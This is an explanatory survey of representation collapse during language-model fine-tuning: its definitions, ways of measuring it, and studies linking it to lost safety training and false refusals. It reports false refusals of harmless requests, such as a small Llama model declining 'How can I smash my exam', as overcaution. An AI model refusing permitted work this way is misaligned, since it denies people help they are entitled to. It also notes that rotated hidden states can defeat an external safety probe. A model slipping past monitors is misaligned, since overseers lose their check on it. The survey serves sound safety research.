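# Representation collapse during fine-tuning: how it is detected and whether penalising it preserves general capabilities

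## What representation collapse means

Representation collapse is a loss of information or variety in the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs. In work on language models, the term mostly describes a side effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a narrower task, such as answering medical questions or declining dangerous requests. A fine-tuned model may do the new task well even though its vectors capture fewer differences between inputs than before. Researchers worry that such a model will perform worse on other tasks, learn new ones more slowly, or misjudge which requests to refuse. Definitions of collapse vary, and two studies can report opposite results because they measured different things.

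### Hidden states and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. This vector has 768 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, and 3,584 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A property of the text, such as its language or tone, often corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states rather than to a single entry, so a linear formula can detect it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

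Layers add to the hidden state and do not replace it. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, write the step for token i in two lines:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xₙ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called the MLP processes each token separately. Each layer takes its input from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so a change that fine-tuning makes in an early layer alters the input to every later layer.

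Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, adjusting the weights to make the tokens of each answer more probable. The usual loss has no term for the hidden states, so they can change in any way that helps predict the answers. This makes collapse possible, and a penalty against collapse restricts how the hidden states can change.

Many experiments freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns an update ΔW = (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank and α sets the scale. With r = 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The low rank limits how the weights change, but the hidden states can still span more than 16 directions because the frozen W contributes the same output as before. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation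 Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, therefore do not count a compact update as collapse in itself.

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, often one containing a threatening word. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example "How can I smash my exam next week?", to which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, replied that it could not help. Refusal tests therefore use harmful prompts to check whether the model still refuses, and harmless lookalikes to check whether it refuses too much.

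General benchmarks test broad ability. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics word problems, and BBH has a mix of reasoning puzzles. None of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model can keep its scores and lose its safety training, or the reverse.

### Four meanings of collapse

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) defines representation collapse as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". On this view, a pretrained model's hidden states carry a wide range of information, and fine-tuning discards what the immediate task and training set don't require. Collapse in this sense is hard to measure because it concerns how useful the representations are across a large collection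 of tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues considered estimating the information directly, judged this too unreliable in high dimensions, and instead tested how well a simple classifier could learn other tasks from the frozen hidden states.

*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues, 2022) describes collapse geometrically. If fine-tuning shifts, rotates or rescales the cloud of hidden states, a linear formula can turn the new vectors back into the old ones, so no information is lost. If fine-tuning squashes the cloud onto a line, no linear formula can recover the old vectors. Whether information counts as lost depends on which formulas are allowed, since a large neural network may reconstruct what a linear map cannot. Information loss is in this sense a matter of degree, because the information may remain, but in a form that the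 rest of the model, or a simple classifier, can no longer use.

A second group of researchers uses "collapse" to mean variance concentration, in which most of the variation among hidden states comes to lie along a few directions. Liu, Chen and colleagues define it as a measurable rise in concentration or sameness on a fixed set of texts. The symptoms they list include fewer directions in use, hidden states that point in more similar directions, text domains that are harder to tell apart, overconfident predictions, and LoRA updates that reuse the same directions from one training stage to the next. The choice of texts strongly affects how much collapse is measured. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on time series. Its effective rank, a count of the directions in real use, fell moderately on time-series inputs and sharply on ordinary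 text, so testing only the new task would have missed most of the change.

A third meaning is drift, in which the hidden states for a given text move away from their values in the pretrained model. Some studies compare all the hidden states with those earlier values, while others follow a single direction. Du and colleagues track the refusal direction, which they compute by averaging hidden states over malicious prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Earlier work had found that strengthening the component of the hidden states along this direction makes a model refuse, and that removing it makes the model comply. In the two Llama models and one Qwen model they fine-tuned, the direction turned steadily away from its starting position, fastest in the first pass through the data.

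The last meaning applies only to safety. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, use "safety geometry collapse" to mean that harmful and harmless prompts become indistinguishable in a model's hidden states. They studied guard models, which screen the prompts sent to other models, but one can check for the same collapse in any model trained to refuse harmful prompts.

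A single study sometimes uses more than one of these meanings. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe variance concentrating in a few directions as the share of refusal examples in the training data grows. But the score they compare with the false-refusal rate is the cosine between a main direction of each fine-tuned model and the matching direction of a reference model trained without safety data. The cosine falls from 1.0 to 0.75. This is drift, and it doesn't show whether the variance has become more concentrated.

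### How one kind can occur without another

The differences can be calculated exactly in a toy model whose hidden state has only three numbers, each +1 or −1. The first gives the topic of a prompt (cooking or law), the second its language (French or English) and the third whether it is harmful. The eight possible prompts sit at the corners of a cube, and each of its three directions accounts for a third of the variance. The table below shows the effects of four changes that training might make.

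| Change to the eight vectors | Average distance moved | Variance in the largest direction | Language readable? | Harm readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to the first number | 10 | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply the first number by 10 | 9 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the second number with the product of the first and third | 1 | 33% | No | Yes |
| Replace the third number with the product of the first and second | 1 | 33% | Yes | No |

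Adding 10 causes only drift. Aghajanyan and colleagues used the example of adding a constant to explain why distance from the pretrained vectors is a poor measure of collapse. Multiplying by 10 concentrates nearly all the variance in one direction, but dividing by 10 reverses the change. The third change removes information about the prompt's language while keeping the variance perfectly evenly spread, and it moves the vectors less than either of the first two changes, which lose no information. The fourth makes harmful and harmless prompts indistinguishable but preserves information about topic and language.

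The four meanings overlap. Some drift always accompanies the other three, because fine-tuning cannot produce them without moving some vectors. A complete loss of safety separation also removes the information about whether a prompt is harmful. That information can survive a partial loss. If the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks to a tenth of its size, a linear formula can still separate them, but the later layers may no longer respond to the difference.

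*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance of GPT-2 small's final hidden states. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 29.3 to 269 when only the 32 directions with the most variance were kept, even though they hold 99% of it. Nudging the hidden states along the eight top-variance directions changed the output only about a fifth as much as nudging them along random ones. These results show that a model can work even when its variance is extremely concentrated, and that the directions with little variance may be the ones that matter. They do not show that concentration caused by fine-tuning is harmless, because GPT-2 small was pretrained but not fine-tuned.

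Safety studies appear to conflict on whether fine-tuning brings a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts closer together. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data, although harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups in plots of its hidden states. The paper's explanation is that the model still recognises harm but has become more compliant in general. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-Chat narrowed the gap between the two kinds of prompt in most layers, and narrowed it further when 5% of the training examples were malicious. These findings can both be right, because two groups may move closer together relative to their spread and still look separate in a plot. The studies also used different models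 and training data, and the *DataShield* finding rests on visual inspection for a single model.

The guard models' results are harder to interpret. After harmless fine-tuning, WildGuard refused 1 of 20 harmful prompts, down from 7. Hossain and colleagues measured separation as the distance between the two groups' centres divided by the spread within the groups. This score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, but the plain distance between the centres fell from 11.03 to 7.94. Whether WildGuard's safety separation collapsed therefore depends on which measure is used. Granite Guardian, another guard model, went from refusing 17 of the 20 prompts to refusing none, and its separation fell to exactly zero on every measure. This is the most extreme of the four cases, but a broken training run could also explain the exact zeros and the fact that the model neither refused nor complied on any prompt.

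### Neural collapse and catastrophic forgetting

Neural collapse is a different phenomenon with a similar name. It occurs late in the training of a classifier, when the vectors for examples of one class move towards their average and the class averages spread out into a symmetrical arrangement. It involves no comparison with a pretrained state.

Catastrophic forgetting, a drop in performance on old tasks after training on new ones, is closer to representation collapse, but researchers detect it in the model's behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral models on harmless mathematics, sentiment and code data raised the success rate of attacks, and it treats this loss of refusals as forgotten safety training. Representation collapse is a change in the hidden states, and Razdaibiedina and colleagues define it regardless of how well the model still does its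 pretraining task. The Llama3 model in *DataShield* arguably shows why the distinction matters, since it lost the behaviour but apparently kept the information.

### Cause or companion, rescue or no harm

Researchers study whether representation collapse causes a loss of ability or only accompanies it. They also study whether penalising collapse preserves ability or merely does no harm.

A correlation between collapse and poor performance is weak evidence that one causes the other, because the same training choices can affect both. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models while varying batch size, weight decay and other settings. They mainly measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which turns hidden states into token scores, rather than of the hidden states themselves. Earlier researchers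 had blamed low rank for the decline of some small models late in training. One of these, Pythia-14M, got worse just as its rank dropped sharply. But a closely matched model that Kulkarni and colleagues trained with a small batch size and less data also ended with a low rank, and it did not get worse. Batch size and weight decay strongly influenced rank and also affected performance, so the two could change together without one causing the other. Better evidence would come from changing the collapse while holding the rest of training fixed. Adding a penalty on collapse is an imperfect way to do this, since it may also slow learning in general.

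A penalty preserves general ability only if ordinary fine-tuning would have reduced it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that their penalty on concentrated variance cut false refusals by more than 35 percentage points while scores on MMLU and GSM8K held steady or improved. If ordinary fine-tuning does not lower those scores, the result shows only that the penalty did not harm them. Testing for preservation requires scores from the model before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the penalty. It also requires results on the new task, because a penalty can keep hidden states in place by stopping the model from learning. Du and colleagues found that stronger settings of their own penalty made models even safer, but the models learned less of what fine-tuning was supposed to teach them.

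## How changes in hidden states are measured

Researchers measure each kind of collapse differently. They count the directions along which hidden states vary to detect variance concentrated in a few of them, and use similarity scores between checkpoints to detect drift. They use simple classifiers to test whether a given piece of information, such as whether a prompt is harmful, is still easy to read from the hidden states. All of these methods start from a table of hidden states, and how researchers build it can affect the result more than fine-tuning does.

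### From texts to a spectrum

Researchers first run a fixed set of texts, called a probe corpus, through every checkpoint, or saved copy, of the model. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the hidden states comes from the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues use 12,000 prompts with reference answers, balanced across general instructions, mathematics, code, safety, long reasoning and factual text. They feed each checkpoint the reference answers instead of letting it generate its own (teacher forcing), so all checkpoints process identical tokens.

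The next choice is which layers and token positions to measure. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each text, because this vector determines the next prediction and can draw on the whole text. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) uses every token except padding, so 256 texts yield about 31,000 hidden states. Wang studies Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

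For one layer of one checkpoint, the n hidden states form a matrix with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of each vector. Subtracting the average hidden state from every row centres the matrix. If X is the centred matrix, the covariance matrix is

C = XᵀX / (n − 1)

The eigenvectors of C, also called principal components, are perpendicular directions in hidden-state space. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the hidden states along one of these directions. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest. Researchers repeat the calculation at each checkpoint and compare the results.

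### Counting the directions in use

Effective rank turns the spectrum into a count. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

When m directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the effective rank is m. Liu, Chen and colleagues divide it by d, which gives a figure between 0 and 1. The participation ratio is a similar count:

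participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

It also equals m when the variance is split equally among m directions, but squaring gives large eigenvalues more weight. The top-k variance share is the sum of the k largest pᵢ.

Suppose a layer has four directions, with eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1 before fine-tuning and 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards. The eigenvalues sum to 10 both times. Before fine-tuning, their shares of the total are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 1.28, so the effective rank is e^1.28, or about 3.60. The participation ratio is 10² / (16 + 9 + 4 + 1), or about 3.33.

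| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 3, 2, 1 | Eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 3.60 | 2.03 |
| Participation ratio | 3.33 | 1.53 |
| Share of the top direction | 40% | 80% |
| Effective rank formula applied to singular values | 3.88 | 3.28 |

The last row replaces the eigenvalues with their square roots, which are proportional to the singular values of X. Square roots narrow the gap between large and small directions, so the same collapse appears as a fall of 15% instead of 44%. Papers differ in which version they use, and their figures are comparable only if the formulas match. RankMe, a popular measure from computer vision, originally used singular values, but Li and colleagues give that name to the eigenvalue formula. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) instead computes "effective rank" from singular values and averages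 it over batches.

Effective rank and participation ratio usually move together, but they can differ greatly when many directions with little variance each hold a large share of it in total. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that the entropy in effective rank is more sensitive to this tail of small directions. If one direction holds half the variance and 500 others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 45 and the participation ratio is 4. A loss of detail in the tail would therefore mainly affect the effective rank, while growth in a single direction would mainly affect the participation ratio.

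None of these numbers measures what the directions encode or whether the model's performance depends on them. The top-k share is especially easy to misread because it does not reflect how the remaining variance is distributed. Li and colleagues tested whether models depend on their largest directions, using SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they kept only the ten largest directions of Pythia-1B's hidden states, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about the level of guessing. When they removed those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. Five other models showed the same pattern, which is consistent with Quemy's result for GPT-2 small.

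### Average cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words from different contexts. A high average became the standard sign of anisotropy, in which hidden states crowd into a narrow cone.

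Without centring, the average cosine between hidden states is a poor measure of how their variance is spread across directions. Wang shows that when all hidden states have the same length, their average cosine depends only on the total variance around the mean. It therefore measures how large the mean vector is relative to the individual states. A model's hidden states could vary equally in every direction and still have an average cosine of 0.9 if they all contained the same large offset.

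Centring removes the offset, but it also makes the vectors sum to zero. Their positive and negative cosines then nearly cancel, leaving an average close to zero, unless vectors on one side of the mean tend to be longer than those on the other. Squaring the cosines before averaging prevents this cancellation. For many centred states of equal length, however, the average squared cosine is approximately one divided by the participation ratio, so it gives little information beyond the spectrum.

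The main published criticism of cosine-based anisotropy is that a single coordinate can dominate the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split this average into the contributions of each of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average. Removing a single coordinate from XLNet's last layer also changed which pairs of tokens looked similar, so much that the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones.

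These coordinates mattered much less to the models' output. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predicted probabilities. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that the cone is an artefact of a few "rogue dimensions" and not a property of the whole space. Their evidence comes from older models, but newer ones have a closely related problem with extreme values.

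### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two checkpoints directly. If X and Y hold their centred hidden states for the same tokens, then

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. An equivalent calculation makes the meaning clearer: list the dot products between all pairs of inputs at each checkpoint, then take the cosine between the two lists. CKA is high if inputs that were similar in one checkpoint are similar in the other.

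*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) recommended centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks because it ignores rotations and uniform scaling. Two networks trained from different random starts can hold the same information along different axes, so a comparison between them should not depend on the choice of axes. The axes do matter, however, when one checkpoint is fine-tuned from another, because later layers and safety monitors may still rely on the old directions.

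CKA also gives far more weight to high-variance directions than to low-variance ones. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that CKA's response to a change in one principal component grows with the square of that component's variance. If the checkpoint in the four-direction example, with eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, loses every direction but the first, linear CKA between the old and new states is still 0.99.

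The same thing happens in a real model. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first. Their threshold was the CKA distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. The CKA distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, a simple classifier's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing scores 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, crossed its threshold after about 85% of the components had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%.

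CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) moved some of an image classifier's last-layer vectors away from the rest, in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both the old and the new vectors with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's vector far enough also lowered CKA sharply. In another experiment, they retrained the network to have very high or very low CKA between its layers, and its accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%.

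Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA. They note that many applications may never involve the changes they tested, and they advise using several measures together. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that irrelevant noise can also lower the CKA score of otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports the same effect from duplicated or unevenly scaled features. A CKA score, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence of whether information has survived fine-tuning.

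### Principal angles

Principal angles show whether the main directions themselves have moved. Let the columns of U be the top k directions before fine-tuning and the columns of V the top k afterwards. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of k angles between the two subspaces, and their average square gives an overlap score:

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k

The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. When k = 1, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The drift score of Liu, Zhou and colleagues is the unsquared version.

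The overlap depends heavily on k. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4.0 and 3.9, a tiny change can reverse their order. The overlap for k = 1 then falls from 1 to 0, while the overlap for k = 2 stays at 1. The overlap also doesn't measure how much variance each direction carries, so it can stay at 1 even when a layer's variance becomes severely concentrated along its existing directions.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the patterns that features form across the inputs. Invertible linear changes to the hidden states don't affect its score, which suits the view of collapse as lost information, since such changes lose none. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same score to any two full-rank representations when hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

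### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that tests for one specific piece of information in a hidden state h. It computes w·h + b and predicts one label if the result is positive and the other if negative. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and measure accuracy on new ones. A probe for harmful prompts gives far more direct evidence on the safety question than effective rank does.

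Researchers can fit the probe once, on the original model, and apply it unchanged to later checkpoints, or they can refit it for each checkpoint. The unchanged probe tests whether the information is still encoded as it was in the original model, while the refitted one tests whether any linear formula can recover it. Neither shows that the model uses the information. A probe also covers only the properties that researchers have labelled, and it may fit chance patterns when there are few examples and thousands of coordinates.

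An unchanged probe can fail for reasons unrelated to training. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a single typing error rotated the hidden state at that position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, across three models. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need inputs with the same topics, spelling and formatting.

### A shift and a rotation

The toy model shows how the measures differ when its three numbers, for topic, language and harm, have different sizes. Suppose topic is +3 or −3, language is +2 or −2, and harm is +1 or −1, which gives eight possible states. Two possible changes to these states destroy no information. The first adds 10 to the topic number of every state. The second rotates every state by 90 degrees, which moves language to the third position and harm, with its sign reversed, to the second.

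| Measure | Original | Add 10 to the first number | Rotate all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance moved | 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Effective rank | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Participation ratio | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share of the top direction | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Average cosine, uncentred | −0.14 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| Average cosine, centred | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Linear CKA with the original, centred | 1 | 1 | 1 |
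| Same formula without centring | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top two directions | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine between old and new harm directions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm probe, unchanged | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Harm probe, refitted | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shift raises the uncentred cosine from −0.14 to 0.93, which looks like a severe collapse. The rotation leaves the spectrum and CKA unchanged, but it makes the direction from harmless to harmful prompts perpendicular to its original direction. A later layer that still uses the third number to measure harm would be measuring language instead. If the later layers rotated to match, the model would behave as before, but an external monitor using the old probe would still fail.

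Fine-tuning does not simply rotate a model's hidden states, although Du and colleagues did see the refusal direction rotate. *GRRR* (2026) found a partly similar change in weights when it compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Training mainly redistributed the weights' energy across directions and left their singular values almost unchanged, even when the models behaved differently. Hidden states also depend on the input, so their spectrum can change even when the weights' spectrum does not. Researchers can detect rotations by pairing CKA with the cosine similarity between each token's old and new hidden states. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses both measures to compare models from different pretraining methods.

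### Choices that change the result

Many language models produce massive activations in a few fixed coordinates and on particular tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes these as values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size. In the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, before any fine-tuning, Wang found that one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 out of 1,024, so fine-tuning could hardly lower it. Rescaling every token's hidden state to the same length raised the effective rank to 309. The rescaling made almost no difference at the last layer, because the model's final normalisation had already evened out the lengths.

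One way to limit the influence of extreme values is to rescale each token, as Wang does, so that a few long vectors don't dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, subtracting the mean alone was not enough. Wang avoids standardising coordinates because unequal variance is part of what researchers studying collapse want to measure.

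The hidden state of a text's first token often differs from those of other tokens. In most layers of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between first tokens, compared with 0.62 between tokens at other positions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the token with the massive activation keeps nearly the same direction whatever the input. Including such tokens in a measurement can hide changes in the others. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore separate prompts, early and late parts of answers, reasoning and refusals. Refusals need particular care because stock phrases produce similar hidden states in any model.

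**Centring** the hidden states can reverse a measured trend. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B at 15 times the normal learning rate in three runs with different random seeds. The centred version of RankMe fell in all three, while the original uncentred version rose in two. Liu, Chen and colleagues centre the data for their spectrum, but their printed CKA formula uses the symbol for uncentred hidden states. If their code follows the formula, part of the drift they report could be a harmless shift like the one in the table.

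After centring, n hidden states can span at most n − 1 directions, so the sample size limits how many active directions a study can find. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the spectra of a Qwen and a Llama model dropped to near zero after 50 to 140 directions, and inferred that most of the space is inactive. The study used 200 prompts, so it could have found at most 199 active directions among the 2,048 and 4,096 available.

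Small samples bias the participation ratio well before they reach this limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation for P inputs and Q recorded features:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

The Q term matters in brain research, where scientists record only some of the neurons. Language model researchers can record every coordinate of a layer, so their main concern is the number of inputs. If the true participation ratio is 300, the formula then gives about 120 for 200 inputs and 291 for 10,000. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator that averages only over combinations of distinct inputs and features.

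*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that noise has the opposite effect, because it adds variance in every direction and raises the participation ratio. Reported values should therefore include the sample size. Li and colleagues say their spectral measures need about 10,000 samples. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents provide less information than 10,000 separate texts.

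Small samples also distort comparisons between checkpoints. Two unrelated sets of random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have an expected linear CKA of about 0.95 with 200 samples and 0.04 with 100,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this kind of bias. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a related problem, relevant to principal angles, in a study of gradients. With 200 samples, the top 128 directions differed between two halves of the data. Low overlap between checkpoints is weak evidence of change unless two samples from the same checkpoint overlap much more.

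Mixing different kinds of text in the probe corpus can greatly change the spectrum. Suppose hidden states for code have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, and those for prose have the same spread around a different average. The participation ratio is 100 for either kind alone. If the two averages are 20 units apart along one of these directions, an equal mixture has variance 101 in that direction and a participation ratio of 3.9. Fine-tuning that pushed code and prose further apart would look like collapse on the mixed corpus, even though the two had become easier to distinguish.

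The best texts for measuring changes in hidden states depend on the purpose of the measurement. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that a fixed general corpus allows clean comparisons but may understate changes in the area the model is learning. Texts from that area show these changes better but make successive training stages harder to compare. The model's own answers reflect its actual behaviour, but their wording changes from one checkpoint to the next.

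### Typical values and their use as an alarm

There is no standard value for a healthy effective rank. In the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, Wang measured 193 at the last layer, or 19% of the 1,024 coordinates, and 30% at the middle layer after rescaling. Liu, Chen and colleagues report 74% for Qwen2.5-1.5B before fine-tuning. The models and texts differ, and the formulas may differ too. Computing Wang's last-layer figure from singular values instead of eigenvalues, and without centring, raises it to 75%.

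Different measures can give very different dimension counts for the same hidden states. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes an unusual small model with 2,496 numbers in its state. The participation ratio was 398, but it took 1,131 directions to reach 90% of the variance. The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, was 40. Methods based on nearest neighbours give even smaller numbers because they estimate how many ways a hidden state can vary locally. By this measure, a curved sheet is two-dimensional even though it bends through three dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

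Changes within one model are easier to interpret than absolute values, but a fall in rank is not a reliable warning sign. Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B repeatedly on the same eight examples. Its loss on other texts, a measure of how badly it predicts them, ended 75% higher than after normal training. Its effective rank was also higher, at 329 instead of 175, so judging by rank alone would have made the worst model look the healthiest.

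Wang then built an alarm that monitored five measures for movement in either direction, and tested it on nine damaging runs (three kinds of training with three seeds each). It went off within 60 steps every time. But the loss on the same probe texts crossed its own threshold at least as early in eight of the nine runs, and the alarm also went off in all three normal runs held back for testing. The hidden states were more useful for telling kinds of damage apart, since centred RankMe rose with repeated data and fell with an excessive learning rate. All these results come from one small model.

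## What fine-tuning does to the spread of hidden states

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning concentrates hidden states in fewer directions. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that effective rank fell at every stage of a training sequence, while Li and colleagues found that it rose throughout supervised fine-tuning. Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "rank" to describe hidden states, weights and the updates that training makes to the weights. Any one of these can become more concentrated while the other two do not.

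### A falling rank over successive stages

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, first on general instructions and then on more specialised data. Liu, Chen and colleagues studied how the effects build up. They trained open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, mostly with rank-16 LoRA, and ran the same 12,000 probe texts through every checkpoint. They also trained each checkpoint briefly on a new task from outside the sequence. The resulting later-learning score shows whether the model has become harder to teach. Their fullest figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

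| Checkpoint | Effective rank (share of dimensions) | CKA with base | Output entropy | Later-learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 0.71 | 0.93 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 0.66 | 0.86 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 0.80 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| After safety | 0.58 | 0.72 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| After a refresh | 0.64 | 0.78 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

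Output entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so a lower value means more confident predictions. The refresh, a short extra round of general instruction training, restored over a third of the lost effective rank and over two-fifths of the lost later-learning score.

The later-learning score fell most after safety training, by 4.2 points. But safety came last, so the drop could reflect the safety data, the three stages before it, or both. Effective rank fell by 0.05 after safety training, the same as after mathematics. Output entropy fell most after safety training, by 0.53, compared with 0.24 or less at each earlier stage. Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained models in other orders, including one with safety first, but they show those results only in plots, without the values. In another of their tables, safety has the lowest later-learning score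 in all five models, but it is unclear whether "safety" there means the data the model had already trained on or the new task it was learning.

Across the six checkpoints in the table, the later-learning score has a correlation of 0.99 with effective rank, an equally strong correlation with output entropy, and one of 0.97 with CKA. All these measures worsened together through four stages and recovered together after the refresh, so six points from one sequence are not enough to tell which of them matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a regression that could help. It predicts the score from effective rank, average cosine similarity, CKA, output entropy and the overlap between LoRA updates, while allowing for differences between model families and training sequences. They do not report its coefficients, so readers cannot check how much effective rank adds to the other predictors.

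In their theoretical argument, a falling effective rank could make learning harder. Effective rank falls if successive training stages keep adding variance to the same few directions. Suppose a new task requires the model to separate examples along a direction in which the hidden states have variance σ². In a simplified linear model, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/σ², so halving the variance doubles the data required.

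However, adding variance to some directions doesn't by itself remove variance from the direction the new task needs. Transformers rescale hidden states before each attention and MLP step, so growth in a few directions can shrink the others in relative terms. The harm is plausible, but it depends on which directions the new task uses, which effective rank does not measure.

The refresh is weak evidence that restoring rank restores the ability to learn, because the extra general training could have helped with the new task in other ways. A better test would be to train on the same data with and without a penalty, such as the cosine penalty that Liu, Chen and colleagues propose.

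### A rising rank during supervised fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank in Tülu 3.1, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and rose again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during the last stage, in which reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

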